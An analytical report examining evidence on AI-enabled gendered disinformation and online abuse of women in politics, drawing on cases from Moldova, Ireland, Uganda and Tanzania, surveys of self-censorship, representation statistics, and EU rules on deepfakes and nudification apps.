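A much larger effort preceded the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Overload had been targeting Moldova since April, and Storm-1516's output peaked in September. Both networks use cloned voices in their videos. Overload made more than 700 videos in 2025, and nearly half of those impersonating people or organisations were about Moldova or Armenia. Fact-checkers also found dozens of TikTok accounts that posted almost only AI-generated content. Bentzen links these accounts to Overload, which is also known as Matryoshka. TikTok acted against more than 13,000 fake accounts that were active during the election.

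EEAS describes Overload and Storm-1516 as Russia-aligned but has not formally attributed either. Much of the material was in Western European languages, so Moldovan voters were probably not the only audience. Nobody has measured the campaign's effect on the vote. Sandu had won re-election in 2024 and her party kept its majority in 2025, so the campaign failed to remove them, though it may have reduced their vote.

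Armenia is a useful comparison because the same networks attacked its male prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. EEAS found that both he and Sandu faced accusations of moral depravity, corruption, obedience to the West and surrendering their country's sovereignty. False stories also accused Pashinyan and Sandu's party of exploiting minors. The clearest difference was in how each leader supposedly threatened national identity. Stories about Sandu used LGBTQ+ themes to present her as an enemy of traditional values, while those about Pashinyan claimed he wanted to replace Christian symbols with Islamic ones.

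This suggests that the networks chose Sandu mainly for her politics. It doesn't rule out sexism in the attacks, because a comparison of themes would miss a sexist tone or a sexualised picture.

### Ireland: an unknown perpetrator

Gráinne Seoige, a former television presenter, stood for Fianna Fáil in Galway West in Ireland's general election of November 2024. Midway through the campaign, people she knew told her that a fake sexual image of her was circulating on WhatsApp, according to The Journal's *Gráinne Seoige says fake sexual image of her circulated during election campaign*. The police dropped the case because the people who had passed on the image refused to give any more information. Whoever made the image could have been a political opponent, a foreign agent or someone with no political motive.

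It isn't certain that the maker used AI either. Seoige describes the image as AI-generated, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1419* uses the more cautious "purportedly". The Irish Times' *Gráinne Seoige calls on Government to pass law* (2026) describes the image as "widely shared", but WhatsApp messages are private and there is no public count.

Seoige has said that the image seriously affected her and her campaign because she had to suppress the shock and keep meeting voters every day. She did not win a seat, though her running mate did, and it is impossible to tell from that result how she would have done without the image. The Galway Advertiser's *Seoige speaks on election nightmare* quotes a statement in which she says that she accepted the result, withdrew from political life and doesn't intend to stand again. Her withdrawal fits Bentzen's argument that such attacks deter women,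 but the defeat alone could also explain it.

The image appeared during an election campaign in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, and an Irish partner recorded 55 incidents of violence, harassment, threats and smears in the five weeks before the vote. Of these, 31 took place online and four involved physical violence, according to ISD's *Political violence, harassment, intimidation & threats during Ireland's 2024 general election campaign* (2024).

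A year later, a deepfake video seemed to show Catherine Connolly pulling out of Ireland's presidential election. Meta removed it, according to news reports collected in the OECD's *AI Deepfake Video Disrupts Irish Presidential Election* (2025). Connolly already had a significant lead over Heather Humphreys, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted at the time, and went on to win. The attack had nothing to do with Connolly's gender, and her main rival was also a woman.

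### Uganda and Tanzania: cloned voices

*The Evolving Role of Deepfakes in Shaping Gendered Disinformation Targeting Women* (Nyamwire and Iyer, 2026) collects cases from recent elections in Uganda, Tanzania, Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire. Local organisations monitored social media in each country.

In May 2025, an AI imitation of the voice of Uganda's Speaker of Parliament went viral on TikTok. In the clip, she seemed to criticise the president for apologising to the kingdom of Buganda while ignoring atrocities in other regions. A university student who made online content pleaded guilty to creating and sharing it. The clip circulated days before the Speaker collected nomination forms for a senior party post, and Nyamwire and Iyer take this timing as a sign of a political motive. They report no audience figures or measured effect on her career.

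Another Ugandan fake was a compromising video with a young parliamentary candidate's face on someone else's body. When her supporters called it a deepfake, critics spread a rumour that she had leaked the video herself to get attention. A denial can therefore give attackers new material, and counting the video's views would not measure that harm.

A fake video of Tanzanian President Samia Suluhu Hassan combined real footage of her at the United Nations in 2021 with an AI-generated voice. In it, she seemed to praise a Kenyan journalist who had reported on protest deaths and to offer him her daughter. Fact-checkers at Africa Check traced the footage, but the video's maker is unknown. Two other false videos about the Tanzanian election used real recordings of unrest in Kenya and Nepal with misleading captions and no AI.

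Nyamwire and Iyer mostly describe older methods in Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire, such as rumours of affairs and sneers at women's looks or marital status. One Cameroonian woman left the race to escape the abuse. That is the most concrete political effect in any of these cases, and the report mentions no deepfake of her.

The monitors found fewer deepfakes of men in politics than of women, but they were looking for attacks on women. Nyamwire and Iyer acknowledge that the lack of systematic data by gender limits direct comparison. They also write that gendered disinformation spreads faster than the truth, but give no measurements to support this.

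### How much of the hostility needs AI?

Domenico Cangemi's *Hate speech patterns targeting Italian women politicians* (2026) covers everyday abuse as well as spectacular cases. According to EDMO, the study analysed the top 100 comments on each post. Cangemi narrowed about 775,000 comments to 35,000 and sorted these into categories. About 6,000 fit neither of the two main categories, "humiliating" and "sexist". Among the rest, humiliating comments were about four times as common as sexist ones.

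If no comment is in both categories, roughly 23,000 comments were humiliating and 6,000 were sexist, or 3% and 0.7% of the original total. The sexist ones include sexual insults, remarks about women's bodies and orders to go back to the kitchen. The humiliating ones include insults such as "clown" and "rubbish", and accusations of incompetence or corruption. "Useless" is the only word among the ten most frequent keywords for every politician in the study, but it is not sexist in itself, because people write such things about men too.

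Much of the material has an obvious human source. A trade union leader called Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni a "courtesan", and commenters then used the word for women in several other parties. Other comments revive a sexual rumour from the Berlusconi era or anger over a 2017 vaccination law. The false stories and conspiracy theories that Cangemi counts appear in at most 438 comments, just over 1% of the filtered set.

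Some comments look coordinated. One hateful sentence appeared 38 times in nearly identical form under a single politician's posts, though this takes only copying and pasting. A language model could have worded each comment differently, so some AI-written abuse in the data may have gone unnoticed.

Older research does compare women with men. *Is toxicity towards Italian politicians gendered?* (2022) examined 163,544 Twitter replies to 123 women and 121 men before Italy's 2022 election, and found that women were targeted more. The election was two months before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbots that followed can't have caused the gap, though they may since have widened it.

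Two studies of the 2024 European elections also found differences in the online abuse of women and men candidates. ISD's *Crushing Comments* (2025) reports that in France, Germany and Hungary, women candidates' TikTok videos received substantially more hateful comments than men's. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre analysed 3.2 million replies on X to 88 candidates. *Women in politics targeted with more personal, sexualised attacks*, an Irish Examiner article by its researchers, reports that one in four women received sexual comments. Neither finding distinguishes abuse written by people from abuse written by AI.

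AI at most facilitates written abuse, since people were already producing plenty of it. Bentzen's word "enabling" is a better fit for cloned voices and realistic sexual images, because few people could make them before AI.

### Who benefits, and what spreads the attacks

Bentzen sees a strategic motive for authoritarian regimes to use gendered attacks. These attacks take little effort because they draw on existing prejudices, and they can discredit a particular opponent while warning other women what they might face in public life. According to EDMO, Bentzen added at the May session that such stories help these regimes divide democratic societies.

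The motive is plausible, and there is evidence that authoritarian states try to silence critics. The EEAS describes how Spamouflage used AI to impersonate a Chinese dissident, making the dissident appear to accuse the Spanish government and a human rights group of corruption. But the EEAS doesn't give the dissident's gender, and it says that attacks on individuals are mostly attacks on what they represent. A regime may well choose its targets for their politics and then use a woman's gender to attack her. If it also wanted to drive out women because they are women, they should be overrepresented among its targets, but nobody has shown this with the EU data.

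Lucina Di Meco focuses more on the platforms. According to EDMO, she argues that their business models reward harmful content because it keeps people engaged, so rules should address algorithms as well as individual posts. This would explain why abuse spreads even without a foreign campaign. Regulating platforms is also more practical in one respect, because a company such as TikTok is much easier to identify than an anonymous abuser.

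The cases support this view only in part. The Ugandan voice clip went viral on TikTok, where an algorithm helps decide what people see. Seoige's image spread on WhatsApp, where people forward messages themselves, so engagement algorithms can't explain its spread. WhatsApp's design still matters, because forwarding is quick and hard to trace. Most of the networks in the FIMI report failed to attract real attention even with thousands of fake accounts, so platforms don't automatically reward all false or hostile content.

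### What counts as gendered disinformation

Campaigners and critics disagree about whether the EU does too little or too much about gendered disinformation. The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (2025), an advocacy group, complained that the new European Commission's plans did not address the problem separately. Tuul (2026) reported on the website Freedom Research that the Commission's new gender equality strategy lists "anti-gender narratives" among the threats to women.

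Di Meco's concept of gendered information warfare covers both attacks on individual women and the distortion of gender to create moral panic and attack equality policies. The objection to such a broad category is that it can include lawful political opinion. Some of these campaigns use false claims, but a person can oppose gender quotas honestly, and calling that disinformation would treat a policy disagreement as a security threat.

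Di Meco argues that the platforms already limit free speech, and she rejects the idea that regulation threatens it. She has a point, because a woman who stops posting to avoid abuse has lost some of her freedom to speak. But this doesn't settle which statements the label should cover.

It helps to ask separately whether an attack contains something false and whether it uses the target's gender against her.

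| Example | False claim or fake recording? | Uses her gender? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual image of Seoige | Yes | Yes |
| Video of Connolly withdrawing | Yes | No |
| Cloned voice of Uganda's Speaker | Yes | No |
| "Go back to the kitchen" | No | Yes |
| "Useless" | No | Not by itself |

Only the first example clearly fits the term. Telling a politician to go back to the kitchen is sexist abuse, which may do just as much harm, but it contains no factual claim to check. Nyamwire and Iyer use a wider definition. They treat the Speaker's cloned voice as gendered character assassination, although the same trick would have worked on a man. Their cases from Côte d'Ivoire include a young activist whose critics questioned her integrity after she agreed to work with the ruling party. Some of that abuse may have been sexist, but people also criticise men for changing sides.

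A loose definition of gendered disinformation is most dangerous when the woman under attack runs the government. One of the posts that passed off footage from Nepal as unrest in Tanzania also accused President Samia of arresting her critics. If the authorities could treat the whole post as gendered disinformation, they could suppress this political criticism along with the misleading footage.

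## Surveys and statistics on women's participation

Many women in public life censor themselves because of online abuse. In a German survey, women who had experienced it were about twice as likely as men to have considered leaving politics. These findings support Bentzen's cautious claim that the pressure "can hamper" participation. The claim that AI often accelerates reversals of earlier gains has much weaker support. Most long-running measures of women's presence in politics and the news have either kept rising slowly or stalled, and the slowdowns mostly began before ChatGPT was released.

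### Self-censorship in UN Women's survey

Between August and November 2025, researchers surveyed women journalists, activists and human rights defenders in 119 countries for UN Women. They published the results in two reports with the main title *Tipping point*. The first (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) covers abuse against these women, and the second (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) covers its effects.

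Of the 641 women, 70% had experienced online violence in the course of their work. Some 41% said they censored themselves on social media, and 19% said they did so at work. The women chose these answers from a list of possible reactions to online violence and could tick as many as applied.

With this wording, any silence a woman reports is counted as caused by abuse. Someone who posts less partly because of abuse and partly because her employer dislikes controversy would probably still tick the box. "Self-censor" can also mean anything from deleting a joke to dropping an investigation.

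The base for the 41% seems to include women who had never experienced online violence, since almost as many journalists answered this question (351) as the one about exposure (354). If only women who had experienced abuse ticked the box, about 59% of them did so (0.41 / 0.70).

The researchers also asked the women whether, to their knowledge, any of the abuse had involved AI. Of the 558 who answered, 24% said yes. The figure was 30% for writers and other public communicators and 19% for journalists. Posetti and colleagues call this "strong evidence" that AI already plays a significant role in online violence against these women.

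The 24% seems to be better evidence of what the women believed than of how often abusers used AI, because victims often can't tell whether AI was involved. A woman will usually recognise a fake video of herself, but a threat written by a chatbot looks much like any other threat. Only 6% of the women reported deepfakes or other manipulated images, so most of the AI-assisted abuse must have taken some other form.

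Neither report compares self-censorship among women who had faced AI-assisted abuse with self-censorship among women who had faced only other kinds. The researchers could do so with the answers they already have. The comparison would be directly relevant to Bentzen's argument, though women who report AI-assisted abuse may also have received more abuse overall.

Some of the pressure to withdraw comes from the police. Among women who had reported online violence to the police, 24% said officers made them feel responsible for protecting themselves, for example by leaving social media or avoiding controversial subjects in public.

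### What a self-selected sample can establish

The researchers distributed the survey through the networks of UN Women, UNESCO, the International Center for Journalists and their partners, and participants helped to recruit others (snowball sampling). This kept out fake responses, but it mostly reached women connected to organisations that work on equality or journalists' safety. The survey received 1,588 valid responses, and the researchers based the reports on the 874 people who answered all the key questions.

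Women who have suffered abuse have more reason to finish a long questionnaire about it. Suppose that a quarter of all women in these professions censor themselves, and that they are twice as likely as the others to take part. The survey would then find a rate of 40%:

(0.25 × 2) / (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1) = 0.40

The real bias could be smaller or larger, or in the opposite direction if the worst-affected women avoid the subject. Posetti and colleagues acknowledge that the results cannot be generalised, but think many of the patterns may apply more widely.

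The survey still establishes that the problem is real and widespread, since about 260 women said they censored themselves on social media. Some described serious consequences. One journalist and community organiser resigned in December 2023 because of the pressure and was living on rice porridge.

But the survey can't show that women censor themselves more than men, because both reports cover only the women, although 210 men also completed it. It also has no baseline from people outside these professions. In a representative German survey from 2024, which HateAid summarises in its own research, more than half of internet users said that they expressed political opinions less often, joined fewer discussions or worded posts more carefully because of online hate. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison with the 41%, but self-censorship is clearly common among ordinary users too.

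The only comparison over time concerns journalists. The share of women journalists who said they censored themselves on social media rose from 30% in a similar survey in 2020 to 45% in 2025. Posetti and colleagues describe this rise of 15 percentage points as a 50% increase. The difference is too large to be due to chance alone, but it could also reflect a change in who chose to respond.

The share of women journalists who linked offline attacks or harassment to online violence rose from 20% to 42% in the 2025 survey, while the share who had experienced online violence barely changed (73% to 75%). A change in the sample doesn't fully explain the larger increase. If the survey had just attracted more victims, both shares should have risen sharply. The abuse may have become more frightening without reaching many more women.

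AI could have contributed to that change, as could a more hostile political climate or weaker moderation by platforms. ChatGPT was released about halfway between the two surveys, so they cannot show whether self-censorship started to rise before or after its release.

### Women and men in German politics

HateAid's *Under attack & abandoned* (2025) compares women's and men's experiences of digital violence, which covers insults, threats, leaked photographs and sexual deepfakes. The Technical University of Munich and HateAid, a German human rights organisation, surveyed 571 women and 543 men between April and October 2024. Two thirds of the respondents were politicians, mostly in local government, and the rest included activists, academics and journalists. Some 63% of the women and 53% of the men had experienced digital violence.

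| Among people who had experienced digital violence | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Limited their use of social media | 66% | 53% |
| Reported a negative effect on their political engagement | 47% | 34% |
| At least sometimes considered turning down a more exposed position | 49% | 30% |
| Considered leaving politics entirely | 22% | 10% |
| Feared that fake nudes or real intimate images of them would appear online | 25% | 13% |

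The 22% is a share of the surveyed women who had experienced digital violence, not of all women in German politics. HateAid's full German report, *Angegriffen & alleingelassen* (2025), counts 362 such women, so roughly 80 had considered leaving. That is about 14% of all the women in the survey, compared with about 5% of all the men.

Women in the sample were more likely than men to experience digital violence, but this explains little of the gap. If women had experienced it as often as men did, about 12% would still have considered leaving (0.53 × 0.22). Most of the gap must come from the kind of abuse women receive or how they respond to it.

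The kind of abuse differs a lot between women and men. Almost a quarter of the affected women had received threats of sexual violence, compared with 3% of the affected men. Affected men were more likely to have received other physical threats, such as beating or murder (51% against 43%). The researchers suggest that sexualised attacks may have a stronger emotional effect because people find them especially humiliating.

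The sample is not representative because people volunteered after getting an email or a phone call, or after meeting the researchers at an event. But the researchers recruited women and men in the same way, so the gap between their percentages is more reliable than either percentage alone. The gap could still be misleading if men are less willing to admit that abuse has made them think about giving up.

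A survey of current politicians also misses many who have already left, which could make the effect look smaller. One of the 12 women who gave longer interviews, a federal politician, had decided to resign and leave party politics. However, 90% of the politicians surveyed could imagine taking on more political responsibility. Some people evidently consider leaving and still want to advance, so the 22% figure is a poor forecast of how many will leave.

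In a 2021 German survey of more than 800 politicians and officeholders, which HateAid also summarises, women were less likely than men to report attacks on social media (60% against 74%) but more likely to find digital violence a burden (41% against 26%). Counting how many people receive any abuse can therefore miss the difference in burden, which matters more for participation.

Little of the Munich study is about AI. Apart from the fear of fake or leaked intimate images, its main findings concern digital violence in general, including insults, which can be made without AI.

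### A random sample of parliamentarians

The best recent attempt at random sampling comes from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments. In *When the public turns hostile*, Bergia and Weinberg (2026) randomly selected 3,390 members of parliament (MPs) from the IPU's database, but only 115 (3.4%) replied. Random selection protects against bias only if most of the people selected answer, so the result is again close to a self-selected sample.

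The researchers also invited every MP in Argentina, Benin, Italy, Malaysia and the Netherlands to take part. Among those who did, 76% of women and 68% of men reported violence from the public, online or offline. Argentina's results are somewhat reliable because 48% of its MPs responded. There, 82% of women and 70% of men reported online violence in the previous year, but men reported more offline violence (35% against 27%). Both gaps are rough estimates because only 76 women and 83 men responded.

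The global results are less clear. According to the executive summary, women were slightly more likely than men to report online insults (94% against 89%), but according to the chapter on the global survey, men reported more of almost every kind of online violence, including insults. In both, women were more likely to report sexualised abuse. The survey is therefore not good evidence that women MPs everywhere receive more online abuse overall.

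In the global survey, 33 MPs had considered avoiding public statements, 19 had considered staying out of debates or votes on certain laws, 20 had considered not running for office, and eight had considered resigning. Bergia and Weinberg do not separate these answers by gender, so the results suggest a general chilling effect but do not show that it is stronger for women.

A larger share of women than men thought violence had increased in recent years (44 of the 50 women who answered, compared with 39 of the 64 men). These are impressions from a single survey, and Bergia and Weinberg recognise that such data can't track change over time or establish causes.

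In a press release on the findings, the IPU (2026) attributes the rise in hostility to political polarisation, economic and social pressures, the amplification of anger on social media, and declining trust in institutions. It does not list AI, which could still contribute to several of these, for example by making false stories about politicians easier to produce. But intimidation could also have increased for reasons unrelated to generative AI.

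### Has women's presence fallen?

If online pressure were driving large numbers of women out of public life, statistics on who holds office and who appears in the news should eventually show it. Four long-running measures can help check this. The IPU counts women in national parliaments, and election results show women's share of seats in the European Parliament. The European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE) publishes a gender equality index for the EU, and the Global Media Monitoring Project counts women in the news.

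| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in national parliaments worldwide | 26.5% (January 2023) | 27.2% (January 2025) | Rose slowly |
| Women in the European Parliament | 40.6% (2019 election) | 38.5% (2024 election) | Fell |
| EU Gender Equality Index | 70.2 (2023 edition) | 71.0 (2024 edition) | Rose |
| Women among people in the news | 25% (2020) | 26% (2025) | Barely changed |

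The worldwide share of women MPs has grown since 1995, when it was 11.3%. Growth slowed from 0.6 percentage points a year in 2020 and 2021 to 0.4 in 2022 and 2023, and 0.3 in 2024. The slowdown was already visible in 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. Annual changes this small depend heavily on which countries hold elections, so the slowdown may not have a single cause.

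Scheele (2026), EIGE's director, said in March that about two in three members of national parliaments in the EU were men and that progress towards parity had slowed to "a near standstill". Scheele also warned that online violence could widen the gap. That concern about the future is reasonable, but Bentzen describes a decline, while Scheele reported only that progress had nearly stopped.

Of the four measures, only women's share of seats in the European Parliament clearly fell. The 2024 election brought the first drop since direct elections began in 1979. It took place about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, so the timing fits Bentzen's claim.

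A change in which parties win can produce such a fall without a single woman being deterred. Imagine a parliament with two parties. Half of Party A's members are women, compared with a quarter of Party B's. If A has 60% of the seats, women's overall share is

0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 40%

If A then drops to 50% of the seats and neither party changes its own balance, the result is

0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.25 = 37.5%

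This drop of 2.5 points is slightly larger than the real one. In 2024 the Greens, who have a relatively high share of women, lost seats, while parties further to the right gained seats. Separating this effect from deterrence would require comparing the share of women within each national party before and after the election. Candidate lists would also help, because an attack can deter a woman from standing even if her party wins more seats.

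EIGE's Gender Equality Index covers work, money, knowledge, time, power and health on a scale where 100 means full equality. The rise from 70.2 to 71.0 in the 2024 edition provides little evidence about AI, since that edition relies mainly on data from 2022. EIGE changed the indicators and the way it calculates the score for the 2025 edition, so the lower EU score of 63.4 does not mean that equality declined.

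Every five years, volunteers in many countries analyse one day of news for the Global Media Monitoring Project. Women's share of the people seen, heard or mentioned rose from 17% in 1995 to 24% in 2010 and has changed by only two points since then. The stall began about 12 years before ChatGPT was released. Because one day of news is a small sample, a one-point change could easily be noise.

These measures don't rule out harm from AI. The share of women in parliaments might have grown faster without AI. AI could also be making life much worse for women who stay in their jobs, which a count of seats wouldn't measure.

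Bentzen's claim also extends well beyond parliaments and newsrooms. In the European Parliamentary Research Service summary, the negative effects are visible "across policy areas and across the world", which could include laws on abortion or public attitudes to women at work. Posetti and colleagues cite evidence of this broader backlash from a 2025 UN report, in which almost a quarter of member states said that a backlash against gender equality was undermining their commitments to women's rights. Posetti and colleagues argue that technology enables and worsens such losses, but their survey does not test this.

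### How to test for acceleration

To show that AI was accelerating a reversal, researchers would have to compare the change in trend in places with heavy AI use with the change in places with little. The calculation is

effect on trend = (slope after − slope before, heavy use) − (slope after − slope before, light use)

where a slope is the average change per year. Imagine that before 2022 women's share of candidates was already falling by 0.2 points a year in both groups. Afterwards it falls by 0.8 points a year where AI use is heavy and by 0.5 where it is light. The trend worsened by 0.6 points in the first group and 0.3 in the second, so the estimated effect of AI is an extra fall of 0.3 points a year. The first group's figures alone would have doubled that estimate.

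The calculation works only if the two groups of countries would otherwise have followed similar trends. Countries with heavy AI use tend to be richer and may differ in their media, electoral systems and quotas for women. Researchers could check whether the groups followed parallel trends over several elections before 2022, and leave out countries that introduced or abolished quotas during the period.

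The effects of organised opposition to gender policy are harder to separate from those of AI. If the autocratic governments that Bentzen connects with the backlash also use AI for propaganda, the backlash and the use of AI will increase together. It would help to compare countries with similar political movements but very different levels of AI-assisted abuse. That abuse would be difficult to measure, since chatbot use is a poor guide to how many women are targeted with deepfakes or automated threats.

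None of the surveys or statistics above passes this test. The UN Women comparison has before-and-after figures for journalists, but no comparison group with little exposure to AI. The German and IPU surveys compare women with men at one point in time. The parliamentary and media figures cover longer periods, but don't separate the effect of AI from other changes.

Shultz's preliminary research for EDMO compared legislators in countries with and without explicit laws against sexual deepfakes. Legislators in countries with these laws were less likely to appear on sites that host such deepfakes. The study measured exposure to abuse, so it can't show whether women in countries without them were more likely to leave politics. The laws may also not explain the difference, because countries that pass them may treat women in public life differently.

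Grok's image-editing feature allows a sharper test because it arrived on X on a known date, 29 December 2025, and the company restricted it within weeks. Researchers could count how often women and men in politics posted on X before, during and after that period, and do the same on another platform. If women's posts fell more than men's on X but not on the other platform, that would be good evidence that the tool silenced some women. The Christmas holidays would complicate the comparison, though they should affect both sexes and both platforms.

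To study longer-term effects, researchers could check whether the legislators whom Shultz and colleagues linked to deepfake pornography stand for election again. The 46 women among them from the European Parliament are probably too few. If about 60% of women members normally stood again, the rate among those 46 would have to differ from other women's by about 15 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With the 138 women from national parliaments, a difference of about nine points would be enough. Researchers would also need to compare women of similar age and seniority, since both can affect whether a politician stands again.

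## Evidence on whether laws and platform rules work

Several EU laws now cover sexual deepfakes, but nobody has yet shown that they reduce the number of victims. The best evidence of deterrence is a correlation across eight countries, and the EU's ban on "nudification" apps has applied only since 2 December 2026. None of these laws directly addresses ordinary gender bias in a chatbot's answers.

### Which rule covers which harm

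| Rule | What it covers | Who has to act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, nudification ban | AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or images of child abuse | Suppliers and professional users | 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act, transparency duties | Undisclosed chatbots and unlabelled deepfakes | Suppliers and professional users | 2 August 2026 |
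| DSA, risk assessments | Risks such as gender-based violence and harm to public debate | Very large platforms and search engines | August 2023 |
| DSA, notice procedure | Illegal content that somebody reports | All hosting services | February 2024 |
| Directive on violence against women | Sharing sexual images, real or fake, without consent | Member states, through criminal law | States have until 14 June 2027 |
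| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Use of personal data, including photographs, without a legal basis | Anyone who uses the data for more than private purposes | May 2018 |

Nudification apps turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The EU banned them by amending the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the ban applies from 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). In their October audit, Shultz and colleagues call the amendment "impending", although it was already in force and only the ban had yet to apply.

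Jarovsky (2026) quotes the wording of the new ban in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Companies may not supply an AI system intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. They also may not supply a general image tool without reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it. A company can therefore keep selling an image generator if it filters requests and results and fixes reported loopholes. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small and medium-sized firms).

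The ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is narrower than the "outright ban on AI nudification apps" that Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who led Parliament's work on the amendment, described in a press release, the European Parliament's *AI Act*. According to the regulation's explanatory notes, the ban covers only images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. A realistic picture of a real woman in a bikini usually shows neither, so many of the pictures Grok made in January would not break this rule. The estimate of three million sexualised images is therefore a poor baseline for judging whether the ban works.

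The AI Act's definition of a user also leaves out people acting privately. If a teenager makes a fake nude of a classmate, the app's supplier may have broken the ban, but only criminal law can apply to the teenager. Some details are still open because the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

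The AI Act's transparency duties address deception. Chatbots have to tell users they are AI, and deepfakes need a label, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). AI-generated content also has to carry marks that software can read, though Jarovsky notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. A label could help a voter who sees a fake video of a candidate withdrawing, but it does little for a woman in a fake sexual image.

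Under the DSA, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of their services every year and reduce them. Smaller hosts mainly have to let people report illegal content and then deal with the reports. Shultz and colleagues point out that the 200 sites in their audit are small and often outside the EU, so the strongest duties don't apply where they found the images. Article 26 requires all online platforms except small ones to disclose who is behind advertisements, including those for nudification apps. Shultz and colleagues wrongly limit this duty to very large platforms.

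The 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise non-consensual deepfakes by 14 June 2027, although Henkemeier and Goodger (2026), in *The EU must mainstream gender in AI policy*, write that the directive itself criminalised them. The offence applies only if the maker gives the public access to the fake, so it does not cover a fake nude that never leaves someone's phone. Until every state has changed its law, a victim's protection depends heavily on where she lives. Denmark, for example, now protects a person's voice and appearance as a form of intellectual property.

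Data protection law is broader and older. Shultz and colleagues argue that making a sexual deepfake of an identifiable politician already breaks the GDPR, because the maker processes her personal data without a lawful basis. But the law is hard for victims to use, because they have to discover the image, find an operator who is often anonymous or abroad, and usually request removal one web address at a time.

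### Biased answers

If a chatbot suggests a lower salary to a woman than to an equally qualified man, she has no clear remedy under any of these rules. The AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment software, to look for bias and correct it. But a general chatbot that gives career advice is not normally in that category, and the July amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review.

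The same amendment allows, but does not require, companies to process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in any AI system. It adds little for simple comparisons of women and men, since gender is not among the GDPR's specially protected categories. It would be more useful for testing whether a system treats Black women worse than white women, because ethnicity is one of those categories.

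The DSA may offer another route when a chatbot is part of a very large platform. Such platforms must assess risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to face discrimination, and the European Union regulation makes those assessments the starting point for AI built into the platforms. The Commission could in principle ask X whether Grok gives sexist answers. These rules would be harder to apply to the same chatbot in a separate app, unless the app itself counted as a very large platform or search engine.

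Henkemeier and Goodger of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, see this gap as a flaw in the EU's whole approach. They argue that the new Gender Equality Strategy treats AI mainly as a tool people use to make harmful content, and neglects how its design can reproduce and amplify inequality. They also criticise the code of practice for general-purpose AI models because it does not class gender discrimination as a systemic risk. Each developer decides whether it is one for its own model, and no outsider checks that decision until the EU's AI Office reviews the developer's report.

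The criticism matches the legal position well but the audit results less well, because the same models can favour men in salary advice and women in hiring decisions. Henkemeier and Goodger want technical standards to include methods for auditing bias, which seems more useful than general references to gender. But such a standard would have to specify the task and the reference point, or a company could pass by choosing a test on which its model does well. Some of their other points, including the complaint that the second draft of the code on labelling AI content did not mention gender, may be out of date because they were made in March.

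### Do explicit laws deter deepfakes?

The main evidence that laws deter people comes from Shultz's preliminary study of about 2,200 legislators in eight democracies. Those in countries with an explicit law against sexual deepfakes were "meaningfully less likely" to appear on two dozen deepfake sites, which Shultz reads as a mild deterrent effect.

Legislators in the same parliament are subject to the same national law, so the study has only eight cases for this question, even though it covers 2,200 legislators. If four countries had a law and four did not, one country with several internationally famous women politicians could produce much of the gap between the two groups. Language could also matter, because a site with a mostly English-speaking audience will probably feature more American or British politicians than Danish ones, regardless of Danish law.

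It is also unclear how a national law would protect a country's own politicians. Such a law mainly deters residents, but anyone in the world can make a deepfake of a German minister. The effect is most plausible if most deepfake makers target politicians from their own country, but the study did not identify the makers. Shultz's larger audit of 27 national parliaments did not find the same link.

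The 2024 directive allows a better test of deterrence because member states will change their laws at different times before and after June 2027. Researchers could repeat the same search every few months. If exposure fell in each country after its law changed, but not at the same time in countries that had yet to act, deterrence would be a much more convincing explanation. The researchers should count only images that are still online, because search results can remain long after the images are gone.

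### What happens after a seizure or a report

Shultz and colleagues found that Google still returned results from CFAKE, a site for fake sexual images, for the names of ten MEPs nearly four months after authorities seized the site in June 2026. An earlier check had found 47 CFAKE records more than a month after the seizure. Sites that prosecutors in New York State had seized more recently also appeared in the results for ten MEPs.

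These leftover results do less harm than live images, but they still connect a woman's name with pornography. The audit probably overstates how often people see them, because the researchers used a custom search restricted to known abuse sites. In an ordinary search for an MEP's name, the same results might be many pages down. The researchers also did not test what happens when someone asks Google to remove a result. They recommend that search engines automatically drop every page of a seized site, which looks like an easy improvement because the authorities already know the address.

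The best test of how platforms respond to reports is a 2024 American experiment. Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, then reported half through X's form for non-consensual nudity and the other half as copyright infringement.

| Type of report | Images | Removed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | 25 | 25 | Within 25 hours |
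| Non-consensual nudity | 25 | 0 | Still online after more than three weeks |

Since the images were otherwise alike, the difference must come from how X handled the two kinds of report. American copyright law gives platforms a strong reason to act quickly, because they can lose their protection from lawsuits if they don't. No comparable federal rule covered intimate images at the time. The experiment involved one platform and is now two years old, but it is good evidence that X could remove images within about a day and that legal pressure affects whether it does.

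Advertisers can also comply formally with disclosure rules without identifying themselves. The American Sunlight Project and Indicator found thousands of Facebook advertisements for nudification apps with made-up or unverifiable advertiser names in the legally required fields. Shultz reports that advertisements aimed at Singapore and Taiwan contained genuine details, which led mostly to companies in Southeast Asia. Meta could evidently get real names from some advertisers. Shultz leaves open whether Meta tolerated false names in the EU or whether the rules in Singapore and Taiwan are easier to enforce.

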